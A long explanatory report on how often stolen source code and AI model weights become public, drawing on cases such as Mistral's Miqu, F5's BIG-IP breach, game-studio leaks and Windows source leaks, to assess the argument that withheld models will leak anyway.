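# How often stolen source code and AI models become public

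## What counts as a leak, and why the share that becomes public matters

Software companies and AI developers keep much of what they build secret, but people steal some of it, and owners occasionally release some by mistake. Some copies appear on public websites, where anyone can download them. Others stay with a government, a competitor or a criminal buyer, and outsiders may never learn that they exist. How often thefts lead to public release matters for AI policy because one common argument against keeping powerful models secret assumes that they will become public anyway.

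Some leaked material is posted publicly, while other material may stay with whoever took it. Around 28 January 2024, somebody posted an AI model named Miqu on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing such models, and a link to it appeared on the message board 4chan the same day. The model belonged to the French company Mistral, whose chief executive blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access, VentureBeat reported. In October 2025, the American company F5 announced that hackers working for a state had taken part of the source code for BIG-IP, its products for managing network traffic at large firms and government agencies. The hackers had been in F5's network for at least 12 months, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), whose sources blamed China. *F5 confirms breach linked to nation-state hackers who stole BIG-IP source code* (teiss, 2025) reports F5's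 statement that it had no evidence of malicious use of the stolen data, and mentions no public copy.

Most thefts by spies are probably quiet, like the one at F5, though nobody can confirm this by counting. RAND (2024), an American policy research institute, interviewed 32 experts for a study of how to protect AI models. Many of those who worked in national security said that the vast majority of the most advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public. They meant attacks in general, including sabotage and the theft of other kinds of data, so this is only indirect evidence about code.

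### Source code and weights

Source code is the human-readable text of a program, from which the running software is built. Programmers write it in a language such as C, and for many products another program then translates it into instructions for the machine. Customers usually get only the instructions. They can work backwards from these to see roughly what the program does, but it is slow work. Somebody with the source can simply read how the program checks a password, look for mistakes, or change a few lines and build a version of their own. This was what worried the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, about F5. Its emergency directive, which FedRAMP's *Responding to CISA Emergency Directive 26-01* (2025) quotes, warned that the code could give the hackers "a technical advantage" in finding "zero-day vulnerabilities", meaning flaws that the maker does not yet know about. (FedRAMP is the US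 government's programme for vetting cloud services.)

Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. A language model converts text into numbers, uses the weights to perform a long series of multiplications and additions on them, and converts the result into a prediction of what text comes next. Training typically starts with random weights and adjusts them repeatedly to improve the predictions. For the largest models, the resulting files run to terabytes, and people can't read them as they would read source code. But anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model or train it further, for instance to remove its refusals to help with dangerous requests.

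Weights are worth stealing because they cost far more to produce than to use. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It puts the cost of running a model in 2024 at less than half a cent for roughly 750 words. A thief pays only the running cost. The thief also needs the model's architecture, which specifies how its calculations are arranged, but RAND considers this harder to keep secret than the weights and thinks an attacker might infer it from them.

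A company can also do more to limit the damage from stolen source code than from a stolen model. After its breach, F5 updated its products and replaced the credentials and certificates that the hackers might have seen, so the stolen code describes a product that F5 has since begun to change. Mistral had no such remedy, because a developer can train a better model and make the old one less interesting, but it cannot patch a copy on somebody else's computer. That copy will still do everything it could do on the day it left. AI companies have source code as well, such as the program through which a customer talks to a model, but that program is ordinary software, and somebody who steals it does not get the model with it.

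A thief steals source code or model weights by copying them, which leaves the original in place and the owner's product working as before. Because nothing is missing, the owner finds out by spotting the intruder or unusual traffic, or when the copy surfaces somewhere. The owner also can't reliably recover what was stolen. A thief who hands over a disk may have made other copies, and deleting a file from a website doesn't remove it from the computers of people who have already downloaded it. RAND accordingly sees no value in guarding particular copies of a model once it is publicly available.

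### Theft, exposure and access

Newspapers use "leak" for thefts, accidents and deliberate disclosures by staff. These differences affect the count, so a few terms need precise definitions.

Theft here means taking or keeping a copy without permission, whether the person is an intruder, an employee or a customer. This is broader than the everyday meaning. It includes an engineer who downloads files before moving to a competitor, and the Miqu case, where the culprit's employer had received the model legitimately and only the publication was unauthorized. A court might treat such cases under trade secret, copyright or contract law, but the legal category doesn't affect where the copy went.

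In an accidental exposure, the owner makes secret material reachable by mistake. Around 1996, the games company Electronic Arts put the source code of its football game FIFA 97 on a demo disc, so no one had to break in to get it. A leak at the carmaker Nissan is closer to a break-in. In January 2021, code from its North American branch got out through a server that the company had left online with "admin" as both username and password. An outsider had to log in, but exposure is the better description because the fault was so plainly in the server's set-up.

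Exposures have to be kept out of the count of thefts. Material on a demo disc is public as soon as the disc is released, but a thief has to decide to publish and may have good reasons to keep quiet. Mixing the two would raise the apparent rate of public release without showing how often thieves publish what they take.

The third kind of event is unauthorized access to a model whose weights stay on the owner's computers. Most people use the strongest models over the internet, sending requests to the owner's computers, which run the model and return an answer. Someone with a stolen password can do the same. That can be harmful, but the owner can still close the account, monitor the intruder's requests and keep its filters in place. The owner can do none of this once an intruder has a copy of the weights.

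Distillation is a borderline case. A developer collects a large number of answers from an existing model and trains a new model to imitate them. The new model can gain a good part of the original's ability without the developer obtaining any of the original's files. RAND lists distillation among 38 ways of attacking a model's weights, and Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) says that companies like OpenAI and Anthropic have lobbied the US government for help against its large-scale use. Distillation still doesn't count as a leak here, because the new model has different weights and releasing it would not give anyone the original.

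Publication by the owner is not a leak. For example, in August 2026 Meta chose to let anyone download the weights of its model Muse Glimmer, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026).

### Where a stolen copy can end up

Once a theft has happened, the copy meets one of five ends.

| Outcome | What happens to the copy | Does it count as public? |
|---|---|---|
| Public release | Anyone who looks for it can download a usable copy | Yes |
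| Partial release | The thief posts samples, or a fraction of the haul, and keeps the rest | Counted separately |
| Private sale | A buyer pays for it and does not publish it | No |
| Private use | It stays with the thief or with the thief's employer or sponsor | No |
| Unknown | Nobody outside can say where it went | Left open |

Private sale is a kind of private use, since only a few people have the copy in either case. It has its own row because a thief who wants money has a motive to limit who else gets a copy. In 2003 a hacker in China obtained the source code of the online game Lineage II and sold it to someone in California, who ran a bootleg version on his own servers until the FBI raided his home in 2007. Players could use the bootleg game but could not download its source code, so the case counts as a private sale, not a public release.

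A copy counts as public if people could have got it, even if no one noticed it. In February 2016 the source code of Presto, an engine that the Norwegian company Opera had built for its web browser, appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub. It was there for eleven months before it attracted attention, and GitHub removed it two days later at the owner's request. By the definition above, the code was public from its first day online, and it still counts as public after the removal because no one can tell who had already saved it.

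Partial releases are hard to classify. Thieves often post a few files to prove that they have the rest, and a few files are seldom enough to build the product. A sample of source code may still be of some use, because one readable file can contain a serious flaw. A fragment of a model's weights is much less useful, because a model with half its numbers missing will generally not run or will produce rubbish. Counting every sample as a complete release would therefore overstate what the public gets, but leaving samples out would hide cases in which some material did become public.

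Any classification of a theft is only accurate as of a particular date. F5 discovered its intruders on 9 August 2025, and in September the Justice Department allowed it to delay the announcement on grounds of national security or public safety, CyberScoop reported. Outsiders would not have counted the theft until October. Hackers took the code of pcAnywhere, a remote-control program from the security company Symantec, in 2006, but confirmation came only in January 2012. A private copy can also become public years later, when a buyer falls out with a seller or somebody robs the thief. Because a public copy cannot become private again, the number of public releases from any fixed list of thefts can only grow.

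### Two different rates

A base rate is how often an outcome occurs across a whole class of cases. If 30 of every 100 new restaurants in a city close within a year, then 30 percent is a sensible first guess at the chance that a particular new restaurant there will do so. Details such as a good location may justify changing that guess. Without a base rate, people have no starting point to adjust, and they tend to judge by the cases they remember, which are mostly the dramatic ones.

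Calculating a base rate requires both the number of cases with the outcome and the total number of cases. RAND counts one irreversible leak of a model that ranked among the best of its day, and says that a second case arguably qualifies. One of the two was Miqu. Without the total number of thefts, we can't tell whether two leaks mean that stolen models usually become public, as two out of two would suggest, or that they rarely do, as two out of forty would.

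The rate at which software is stolen is also easy to confuse with the public share, which is the fraction of thefts that end in public release. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 companies have source code stolen in a given year, and five of the 20 stolen copies end up on public websites. The rate of theft is 2 percent and the public share is 25 percent. Multiplying the two gives the chance that a given company has its code stolen and published, which is half a percent. If the fate of four of the other 15 copies is unknown, the public share could be anything from 25 to 45 percent.

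Better security makes break-ins less likely, but it doesn't necessarily change the share of thefts that become public, which depends on who the thieves are and what they want. The thefts in the following sections are evidence about that share, but they provide little evidence about how likely a break-in is.

A low public share would not make a secret safe, since the same secret can be stolen more than once. Suppose four groups each steal the same model, and each theft has a 25 percent chance of ending in public release, independent of the others. The chance that all four copies stay private is 0.75⁴, or about 32 percent, so the chance that at least one becomes public is about 68 percent. Real thefts are unlikely to be this independent or this similar. A spy agency and a teenager who steals out of boredom have different reasons to publish, so an average across both may not be accurate for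 either.

The share that becomes public matters because of the leak-anyway argument, which holds that withholding a powerful model achieves little because somebody will steal or leak it in any case. On this view, the developer gives up the benefits of open release and gets no lasting safety in return. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made a version of this argument in a 2024 essay quoted by TIME. He wrote that most technology companies are far from being able to stop China from stealing their weights, and that a world of closed models would probably leave the best ones with "a small number of big companies plus our geopolitical adversaries". In this scenario, the thieves use the model privately. Startups and universities would still go without it, as would criminals who could not steal it themselves, unless one of the thieves published it or passed it on.

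## Game source code: CD Projekt Red, Half-Life 2 and Nintendo

Thefts of source code from games companies are among the best documented, because players and the games press follow each stage closely. Most of the thieves who have explained themselves wanted money or were fans of the games. These thefts show what happens to stolen code when people are waiting for it, but they are a poor guide to what state hackers, like those who breached F5, do with it.

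### CD Projekt Red, 2021

CD Projekt Red is the Polish studio behind the games The Witcher 3 and Cyberpunk 2077. In February 2021 it announced that hackers had broken into its network, and it published their ransom note. The hackers, allegedly a group called HelloKitty, had encrypted some of the studio's computers. Ransomware gangs normally make money by selling the victim the decryption key, but the studio had intact backups and did not need one, which left the hackers with the threat to publish its data. They claimed to have source code for Cyberpunk 2077, The Witcher 3 and the card game Gwent, along with accounting, legal and personnel documents. They gave the studio 48 hours to reach an agreement before they sold or leaked it all.

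The studio said publicly that it would not give in. It called in the police and forensic specialists, and began contacting people a release might affect.

The hackers then posted the Gwent code on a hacking forum. Broekhuijsen, in *CD Projekt Red Hackers Allegedly Already Auctioning Leaked Source Files (Updated)*, called this a standard tactic, in which a thief releases stolen files in stages to show the victim that the threat is serious. Links to the Gwent files soon appeared on 4chan and other forums, with the main download on the file-hosting service Mega. By the time Broekhuijsen looked, the threads and the download were gone, and he could not check that the files were genuine. Some people presumably downloaded them, but nobody knows how many.

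The more valuable code went up for auction on another forum, Exploit, with a few samples as proof. Bidding opened at $1 million, and $7 million would buy everything outright. The seller withdrew the code from auction within days. According to VGC's *Stolen Cyberpunk and Witcher data reportedly sold after ‘$7 million auction’*, the cyber-intelligence firm KELA reported that the seller had accepted an offer from outside the forum, on condition that nobody distributed or sold the data further.

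There is little evidence that this buyer existed. KELA's account appears to rest on what the seller wrote, and nobody has publicly named a buyer or shown a payment. A seller who received no serious bids would also have had a reason to announce a sale, since an apparent sale makes the next victim more likely to pay. Even if the sale was real, the buyer could not enforce the condition, because the seller could keep a copy and no court would hear the complaint.

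In June the data turned up online. VGC's *Stolen CD Projekt data including Cyberpunk’s source code has reportedly leaked* explains that the main files were behind a password, which the distributors gave to anyone who donated $10. To prove that the collection was genuine, they offered the software development kits for the PlayStation 4 and 5, the Nintendo Switch and the Xbox Series X without a password. Console makers supply these tools to studios, so the free part was largely other companies' property. One user of the games forum Resetera claimed to have obtained the kits. VGC's account relied on the website databreaches.net and a text file posted to Resetera, so the details are second-hand, but the studio said on 10 June that it had reason to believe stolen internal data was circulating on the internet.

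The Gwent code was therefore public, at least briefly, within days of the ransom note. The code for the big games became available about four months later to anyone who paid $10. This report still counts the case as a public release, because anyone who pays can pass the password on. At $10 each, the distributors would have needed 700,000 donors to raise the $7 million that the seller had asked for in February.

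The February sale may have been real despite the June release. The seller may have kept a copy and used it again, or the buyer may have broken the terms. If there was a buyer, the exclusive rights lasted four months at most.

### Half-Life 2, Nintendo and Lineage II

The code of Half-Life 2, a shooting game by the American company Valve, became public much faster. Valve's co-founder Gabe Newell dated the copying to about 19 September 2003, and on 2 October he confirmed that the code on the internet was genuine, so the delay was no more than two weeks. The thief, a young German named Axel Gembe, was a fan who wanted to find out more about the game. He later said that he had not posted the code himself, but had shared it with somebody who broke a promise to keep it private. Other people then circulated a playable version, which showed that the game was far from finished, although Valve had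 been promising it for 30 September. It went on sale in November 2004.

Nintendo's files became public in a similar way, but over a much longer period. Zammis Clark, a British security researcher, broke into Nintendo's servers between March and May 2018 and pleaded guilty in 2019. According to the journalist Jeremy Kirk, Clark passed the data to several acquaintances, who began posting it on 4chan. Some of the leaked material may have come from another source, possibly a contractor that helped design the Wii.

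A small release in May 2018 contained demonstration versions of two Pokémon games from 1997. The source code for several older consoles followed two years later. By early May 2020, about 3 gigabytes had become public, less than 0.2 percent of the 2 terabytes reportedly held on the drive they came from. Larger batches came in July, September, October and December 2020, and another in July 2021. They included source code, prototypes, unreleased games and a manager's old emails. Anyone classifying the theft in 2019 would have recorded nearly all of the material as private, but by 2021 it had become one of the largest public leaks in the history of the industry.

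Clark and Gembe each gave a copy to people they knew and then lost control of it. A thief's intentions are therefore not a reliable guide to whether stolen files will become public once someone else has them. Anyone with a copy can release it in a moment of boredom, vanity or anger.

By contrast, the man in California who bought the source code of Lineage II in 2003 kept it to himself and ran a bootleg version of the game for years. Customers of an online game like this install only the program that draws the world and sends their commands. A separate server program stores the world, enforces the rules and records who owns what. The company runs it on its own machines and never distributes it, so an outsider who wants to run a rival server must either rebuild it by guesswork or obtain the original. The buyer had good reason not to publish the code, since anyone who downloaded it could have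 opened a competing server and taken his players.

### When nobody pays

Hackers published source code stolen from Electronic Arts after they failed to sell it or extort money from the company. In June 2021 they announced that they had taken 780 gigabytes of data, including source code for the football game FIFA 21, and offered it for $28 million. They found no buyer. Criminals who buy stolen data mostly want payment details and passwords, and a football game's source code contains neither. The hackers then tried to extort money from Electronic Arts and posted a 1.3-gigabyte sample in July. When that failed too, they posted the full collection on a forum on 26 July, and it spread from there by torrent, a method of file sharing in which downloaders pass pieces of a file to one another.

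Insomniac Games, a studio owned by Sony, went through the same sequence in a week. In December 2023 Rhysida, a ransomware group that was open about wanting money, put the studio's data up for auction at 50 bitcoin, then about $2 million. Seven days later it published 1.67 terabytes, more than 1.3 million files, including an early playable version of an unreleased game about the comic-book character Wolverine and copies of employees' personal documents. The group said this was the data it had not sold, about 98 percent of the total, which suggests that somebody may have bought the rest.

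In January 2023 hackers tricked their way into Riot Games' systems and took source code for the online games League of Legends and Teamfight Tactics, and for an older anti-cheat program. They asked for $10 million. Riot publicly refused, and an offer to sell the code then appeared on a forum, with bids starting at $1 million. The seller offered evidence of the theft, but no full public copy is known to have followed. Up to the auction, the CD Projekt Red case was almost identical. Somebody may have bought the League of Legends code, or the thieves may have feared the police or lost interest. Riot's outcome should be recorded as "unknown", because outsiders can't tell which of these happened and the code could still appear.

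Game Freak, the Japanese studio that develops the Pokémon games, confirmed in October 2024 that an intruder had accessed its servers that August. By then, a large collection of files was online, including source code, concept art, notes on the games' fictional history, records of company meetings and staff members' personal details. Whoever posted the files said they came from a hack unconnected with the earlier Nintendo leaks. They appeared about two months after the breach, with no public auction.

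### CyberLeek and Grand Theft Auto VI

In August 2026, three months before the release of Grand Theft Auto VI, a person or group using the name CyberLeek began posting clips of the game. Its publisher, Take-Two, had faced a similar leak in 2022, when a British teenager stole early footage of the same game. He was sentenced to seven years in November 2026, according to Martin (2026), in *‘Grand Theft Auto VI’ hacker sentenced to seven years*. The new clips soon suggested that CyberLeek had more than video. GamesRadar+'s *GTA 6 leaks go from bad to worse for Rockstar* describes one in which the player shoots at a wall until the bullet holes spell "LEEK". Whoever made that clip must have had a running copy of the game, but someone else could have posted it.

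Take-Two had the clips removed and asked a federal court for subpoenas to make Microsoft and the chat service Discord hand over account records (VGC, *Take-Two files subpoenas asking Microsoft and Discord for records*). Take-Two's market value fell by $2.8 billion within days, according to IBTimes UK's *Who Is Behind Cyberleek?* (2026).

CyberLeek presented the leaks as a consumer protest, chiefly against the decision to sell the game only as a download. In its manifesto, quoted in Den of Geek's *The GTA 6 Leak Situation Explained*, it told large companies to "behave, or be the next target". On 22 August GAMINGbible's *Prolific GTA 6 leaker threatens to drop entire playable build* (2026) reported that CyberLeek had threatened to release the whole game if Take-Two did not meet its demands. CyberLeek also asked for donations in cryptocurrency, and fans had to donate to vote on what it would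 leak next, according to VGC's *Cyberleek claims to release development build of GTA 6* (2026).

GTA 6 went on sale on 19 November, and CyberLeek released an Xbox version by torrent the same day. Park (2026), in *Cyberleek drops what they claim is a near-complete GTA 6 Xbox build*, reported that the download was about 200 gigabytes. It lacked the executable, the file that starts the program. According to Parreno (2026), in *Cyberleek Is Leaking GTA 6's XBOX Build*, CyberLeek promised to release that file on 23 November, or sooner if its own crypto token reached a market value of 15 million. CyberLeek later released the executable, and modders soon said the game "almost boots" on a PC, according to GamesRadar+'s *GTA 6 PC version is close, modders say after Cyberleek releases executable*.

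CyberLeek published a build, meaning the finished program that a console runs. There is no sign that CyberLeek has the source code. The stolen copy was released publicly, but anybody with the right console could already buy the game. Take-Two has not said how the files got out, so the delay between theft and publication is unknown. The November build may not be the one in the August clips, since CyberLeek described it as an Xbox version "this time" and not a PC one.

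The table lists the nine thefts. Each delay runs from the date of the theft or, if that is unknown, from the first public sign of it.

| Target and year of theft | What the thief took | What became public | Delay | Motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valve (Half-Life 2), 2003 | Source code of an unfinished game | The code and a playable version | Two weeks at most | Curiosity |
| NCsoft (Lineage II), 2003 | Source code | Nothing known from this sale | None so far | Money, to judge by the sale |
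| Nintendo, 2018 | Source code, prototypes, documents | Large parts, in batches | Weeks to three years | Unclear |
| CD Projekt Red, 2021 | Source code of several games, company documents | Gwent, then reportedly the rest for $10 | Days, then four months | Money |
| Electronic Arts, 2021 | 780 GB, including FIFA 21 | The full collection | Six weeks | Money |
| Riot Games, 2023 | Source code of two games and an anti-cheat program | No full copy known | None so far | Money |
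| Insomniac, 2023 | Game builds, company and staff files | About 98 percent | One week | Money |
| Game Freak, 2024 | Source code, art, company and staff files | A large collection | Two months | Unclear |
| Take-Two (CyberLeek), date unknown | Footage and at least one build | Footage, then an Xbox build | Three months from first clip to build | Protest and money |

In seven of the nine cases, a large part of the stolen material became public. That figure is a poor guide to stolen game code in general, because the list omits thefts that were never publicized. The four extortion cases, at CD Projekt Red, Electronic Arts, Insomniac and Riot, are the most informative, because the victim or the thieves announced them before anyone knew how they would end. Three ended in a more or less full release. Four cases are too few for a percentage, but they show that a thief who fails to sell a game's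 code is quite likely to give it away.

### Why players and cheat makers want the files

More people would download a game's source code for pleasure than an accounting program's, because games have millions of devoted players, and some of them want things the maker doesn't offer. Modders, who alter games and add to them, normally use whatever tools the studio provides or take the finished program apart, but with the source code they can change anything.

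Grand Theft Auto VI shows the demand most clearly. Rockstar, Take-Two's studio, had released the game only for consoles. On 21 November, a fan project called Leonida appeared on GitHub. Its developers set out to recompile the Xbox version, translating its instructions into a program that runs directly on a PC. This requires the game files but not the source code, and the developers told users to supply their own copies of the files. Take-Two called that "intentionally misleading", since the project had opened a day after the stolen files began to circulate. GitHub removed Leonida and all its copies, 3,007 repositories in total, according to Output Lag's *GTA 6’s unofficial PC port lasted three days* (2026). The project's Discord server reportedly had nearly 180,000 members, as Free Press Journal's *GTA 6 Unofficial PC Version Taken Down* noted.

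Removing Leonida did not end the effort. Other unofficial versions were already showing the game's first scenes, though at low frame rates, according to Stegmüller in *GTA 6 für PC*. On 2 December, WinFuture's *Fast 8000 GitHub-Repos weg* (2026) reported that almost 8,000 more repositories had been removed but found some projects still online. Take-Two has a commercial reason to persist. It mentioned a "commercial release" on PC when it justified taking down more than 7,000 projects, according to GamesRadar+'s *GTA 6 PC "commercial release" mentioned by Take-Two*. But GitHub can only delete files it hosts, and the torrent has no central copy to remove.

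Cheat makers have a more practical reason to want source code. In an online shooting game, a player's computer often receives the positions of opponents hidden behind a wall but doesn't draw them. A cheat program finds those positions in the computer's memory and draws them. To write one, a programmer has to work out where the game stores the positions and how the anti-cheat software detects cheats, then repeat some of that work whenever the company updates the game. Source code contains both pieces of information in readable form. Riot acknowledged after its breach that any exposure of its code made new cheats more likely. The company could respond as F5 did, by changing the software.

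Public code can also help people attack a game's players. In April 2020 somebody reposted code from Valve's shooting game Counter-Strike: Global Offensive. Valve had given the code to partners in 2017, and it had first leaked in 2018. Some people stopped playing Valve's games online for a while because they feared an attacker could use the code to take over their computers. Valve said it had found no reason for them to worry.

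Much of the use of leaked game material has been harmless, or even scholarly. Nintendo's leaked files contained a 3D model of Luigi for Super Mario 64, which settled an old argument among fans about whether the developers had once planned to include him. People also used leaked source code to trace the original samples in the music of Super Mario World, and rebuilt the soundtrack as it would have sounded before Nintendo compressed it to fit the console. Leaked software helped get a prototype of the WorkBoy working. The cancelled accessory would have turned the Game Boy into a pocket organizer.

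The developers of Dolphin, an emulator that lets a PC run GameCube and Wii games, had perhaps the most obvious use for the leaked Nintendo code, but they stayed away from it. They said that using any of it would immediately end the project, because the emulator's legal position depends on the developers having worked out the consoles' behaviour for themselves. A rival studio would be in the same position, with more money to lose in court. The companies that could afford the code stolen from Electronic Arts could not safely use it, which may be part of the reason the hackers found no buyer at $28 million.

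Fans don't have that problem, and there are far more of them. CyberLeek earned money from a crowd that wanted the files released, so it did not need to keep them exclusive as an auctioneer would. It tied the timing of the release to the value of its token. The distributors of the CD Projekt Red data did something similar on a smaller scale by charging $10 for the password. Where an audience like this exists, a thief who can't find one rich buyer can still be paid for publishing.

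## Windows and other system software

System software is software that other programs depend on, including operating systems such as Windows, the software inside routers and the code that starts up a phone. Its source can help the many people who want to break into the machines that run it, though few would download it for fun, as they would a game's. Large pieces of the Windows source are on the internet. State hackers have also read or copied code at Google, Microsoft and F5, but nobody has reported a public copy of what they took.

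### Windows NT 4.0 and Windows 2000

Microsoft keeps most of the Windows source code secret, but other companies have copies. Mainsoft, a San Jose firm that adapted Windows programs to run on other systems, had licensed the code since 1994. In the second week of February 2004, parts of the source code for Windows 2000 and its predecessor, Windows NT 4.0, began to circulate on file-sharing networks. Somebody then posted them on a few websites, and Microsoft confirmed on 12 February that they were genuine (Fisher, 2004, *Experts Ponder Fallout From Windows Code Theft*).

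The leaked files contained several references to Mainsoft, including its email address. eWeek's *Windows Source Leak Traces Back to Mainsoft* (2004) said the files had apparently come from a Linux computer that the company used for development. Chris Wysopal of the security company @Stake told Fisher that somebody had probably broken into a badly secured machine there, since the alternative was an elaborate frame-up. Mainsoft's chairman promised to cooperate with the investigators but did not explain what had happened. Microsoft (2004) said that the code had not come from its own network, or from the programmes that let customers and governments read its source. Nobody has publicly identified the thief. A man in Connecticut later went to prison for selling copies of the code, which he had found online.

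The public got only part of the source code for Windows NT 4.0 and Windows 2000. ITPro Today's *What the Windows Source Code Leak Means to You* cited estimates of between 1 and 15 percent and said a working Windows could not be built from the files. Microsoft said the same, according to the independent analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2004). The percentages are rough, since eWeek's *Windows Crown Jewels Leaked to the Web?* (2004) put the leak at 13.5 million lines, which would be about 45 percent of a system usually estimated at about 30 million. The NT 4.0 archive was reportedly much more complete than the Windows 2000 one.

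The Windows 2000 files dated from July 2000 and were three and a half years old when they became public. But Microsoft had built its newest systems at the time, Windows XP and Windows Server 2003, on the same code, so a mistake in the old files could easily have survived into those systems.

### Windows XP and Server 2003

The source code of Windows XP and Windows Server 2003 appeared on 4chan in September 2020, in a 43-gigabyte torrent. Much of the rest of the torrent was already public. The Hacker News (2020) listed Windows 10 components that had leaked in 2017, the original Xbox operating system, which had leaked in May 2020, and code for older systems going back to MS-DOS. The leaker, who used the name billgates3, claimed to have spent months compiling the collection and reportedly said that hackers had privately shared the XP code for years. Outsiders don't know who first took the code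 or when, so they can't tell how long after the theft it became public.

Microsoft engineers who looked at the files for Cimpanu's *Windows XP leak confirmed after user compiles the leaked code* thought they were authentic but incomplete. An IT technician known as NTDEV then tested the files by compiling the code into running programs. The XP source lacked many drivers and Winlogon, the program that handles logging in, so it could not produce a full replacement for XP. But the kernel, the core of the system, compiled easily, and the programs NTDEV tried seemed identical to the retail versions. The Server 2003 source was more complete, and NTDEV got a working installation from it after replacing Winlogon, some drivers and the help files.

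Microsoft did not confirm the leak at the time, but according to Endicott's *Windows XP leaked code compiled into working OS to prove authenticity*, it had NTDEV's videos removed with a copyright claim, which comes close to a confirmation. Nobody seems to have published what percentage of either system's code leaked, but the Server 2003 release must have included most of what the system needs. The code was nearly two decades old when it leaked. Microsoft had stopped supporting XP in 2014, though Endicott noted that more than 1 percent of PCs still used it.

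### Cisco, Apple and Symantec

Three months after the Windows leak of 2004, an intruder copied part of the source code of IOS, the operating system of Cisco's routers (unrelated to Apple's iOS). Somebody calling himself Franz shared a link to samples in a chat channel, and on 15 May a Russian security company posted about 13 megabytes of them on its website. The company said the thief seemed to have as much as 800 megabytes, and it took the samples down three days later at Cisco's request, according to Computerworld's *Theft of Cisco source code stirs fears of security threat* (2004). If the thief did have 800 megabytes, less than 2 percent of it became public this way. iTnews' *Swedish hacker indicted for Cisco attack* puts the samples at only 2.5 megabytes, perhaps their compressed size.

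In 2009 American prosecutors charged Philip Gabriel Pettersson, a Swede, with breaking into Cisco and NASA when he was 16. Sweden agreed to take over the prosecution the following year, according to the US Attorney's Office's *Kingdom of Sweden Accepts Request for Transfer of Prosecution* (2010). About 2 percent of the stolen code was released, and nobody outside the case can say what happened to the rest.

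An Apple employee leaked the source code of iBoot, which checks that an iPhone is loading genuine Apple software when it starts. The code therefore interests people who "jailbreak" iPhones, or remove Apple's restrictions from them. According to Motherboard's *How a Low-Level Apple Employee Leaked Some of the iPhone's Most Sensitive* (2018), the junior employee shared the code with a small group of friends, who then lost control of it. The employee took the code in 2016, and it spread more widely in 2017, according to MacRumors' *iPhone source code leaked by Apple employee* (2018). Someone posted it on Reddit that year, but few people noticed, according to Digital Trends. The press paid attention only in February 2018, when another user put it on GitHub.

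iBoot became public with the Reddit post, by the definition used for Opera's Presto. Apple confirmed that the code was genuine, but said that it was three years old and that the security of its products did not depend on keeping their source secret. Apple (2019) was still asking GitHub to remove another copy in September 2019, more than a year and a half after the GitHub post. People who spoke to Motherboard said that the employee had taken more than the files posted on GitHub, so some of what was stolen may still be private.

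Symantec did not know for six years that it had lost the source code of pcAnywhere and several of its Norton security products. It had noticed an incident in 2006 but could not establish whether anybody had taken code, its spokesman said in Wired's *Symantec* (2012). In January 2012 a hacker called YamaTough, who claimed to belong to the Anonymous movement, announced that his group had Norton source code. Symantec at first acknowledged losing code for only two business products. About two weeks later, after reviewing its records, it admitted the larger theft, as SecurityWeek's *Hackers Release Norton Source Code* reported. Symantec worked out the date of the theft afterwards, and wrote in its annual report to investors, *Form 10-K* (2012), only that it "believe[d]" the code had been taken in 2006.

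YamaTough then tried to extort money from Symantec. Email negotiations over $50,000 broke down, and on 6 February a 1.27-gigabyte file appeared on The Pirate Bay, a torrent site, according to Fox Business' *Anonymous Hackers Tried to Blackmail Symantec for $50,000*. Symantec had prepared for this by starting to release patches for pcAnywhere on 23 January (Lennon, 2012, *Symantec Confirms Leak of pcAnywhere Source Code*). A 2012 product needed patches because of code from 2006, which shows how slowly software can change.

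It isn't clear who had the code in the meantime, or whether YamaTough's group stole it in 2006 or got it from someone else. If YamaTough had stayed quiet, the theft would probably not be on any list of source code thefts.

### The wave of attacks that people feared

When the Windows code became public in 2004, Ken Dunham of the security company iDefense told Fisher that flaws in Windows would be much easier to find and that he expected many more that year. Wysopal disagreed, saying that people were already finding severe flaws without the source.

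Within days of the leak, on 16 February, Microsoft began investigating an attack on Internet Explorer that somebody had reportedly worked out from the leaked files. Microsoft said that it had already discovered the flaw and fixed it in the latest version. The leak therefore helped attackers, but only against people who still used older versions.

Nobody has traced a larger wave of attacks to the leak. The Sasser worm, which spread through Windows computers worldwide that May, used a flaw that another security company, eEye, had reported to Microsoft in October 2003, four months before the files came out. WannaCry, which did even more damage in 2017, relied on an attack tool stolen from the US National Security Agency. No famous worm has been traced to the XP leak of 2020 either, though few people were still using XP by then.

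Attackers may not have needed the source code much. In *Stealing Source Code*, Schneier (2012) predicted that Symantec's biggest problem would be embarrassment. A reader of his security blog who analysed finished programs for a living wrote there that any flaw visible in the source can also be found in the installed product, and that the source only lets a few more people find it. The researcher Michael Lynn's work on Cisco routers partly supports this. In 2005 he showed that an attacker could take over the routers, and he had worked from the finished software.

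Another reader of the same post thought the source code was more useful than that because it includes programmers' comments, which the finished program does not. Some of these comments point out weaknesses that nobody has had time to fix. Schneier made his own prediction on 9 January, before Symantec had admitted how much was missing or started to patch pcAnywhere.

The lack of a visible wave of attacks is good evidence against Dunham's forecast, but it doesn't prove that nobody used the files. Attackers have no reason to reveal that they found a flaw by reading leaked code, and victims usually can't tell how an attacker found the flaw. These leaks also don't show what would happen if the complete, current source of a widely used operating system became public. The 2004 files were a fragment, and the more complete 2020 files belonged to systems that Microsoft had already retired.

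### Thefts attributed to states

The companies in the next table have all said that hackers got into their systems. Google said the hackers were in China, and the others said they worked for a state. The last column is based on the companies' statements and filings, except where it mentions the press.

| Company | Intrusion | Attributed to | What happened to source code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Detected December 2009 ("Aurora") | Hackers in China | The hackers stole "intellectual property"; the press later reported that this included source code |
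| Microsoft | 2020 to early 2021 (SolarWinds) | Russian foreign intelligence | They viewed files in a number of repositories and downloaded some components |
| Microsoft | November 2023 to 2024 (Midnight Blizzard) | Russian foreign intelligence | They got into some repositories; Microsoft did not say whether they copied anything |
| F5 | Discovered August 2025 | A state that F5 did not name | They took part of the BIG-IP code and information about flaws not yet announced |

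No public copy has surfaced from any of the four, but they are not equally clear cases of theft. In January 2010, Google disclosed a loss of intellectual property but did not say what it was. That April, The New York Times reported that the hackers had taken the source code of Gaia, the system that checked passwords for Google's services. Google said it had evidence that a primary goal of the attackers was to get into the email accounts of Chinese human rights activists, and code that controls logins would clearly help with that.

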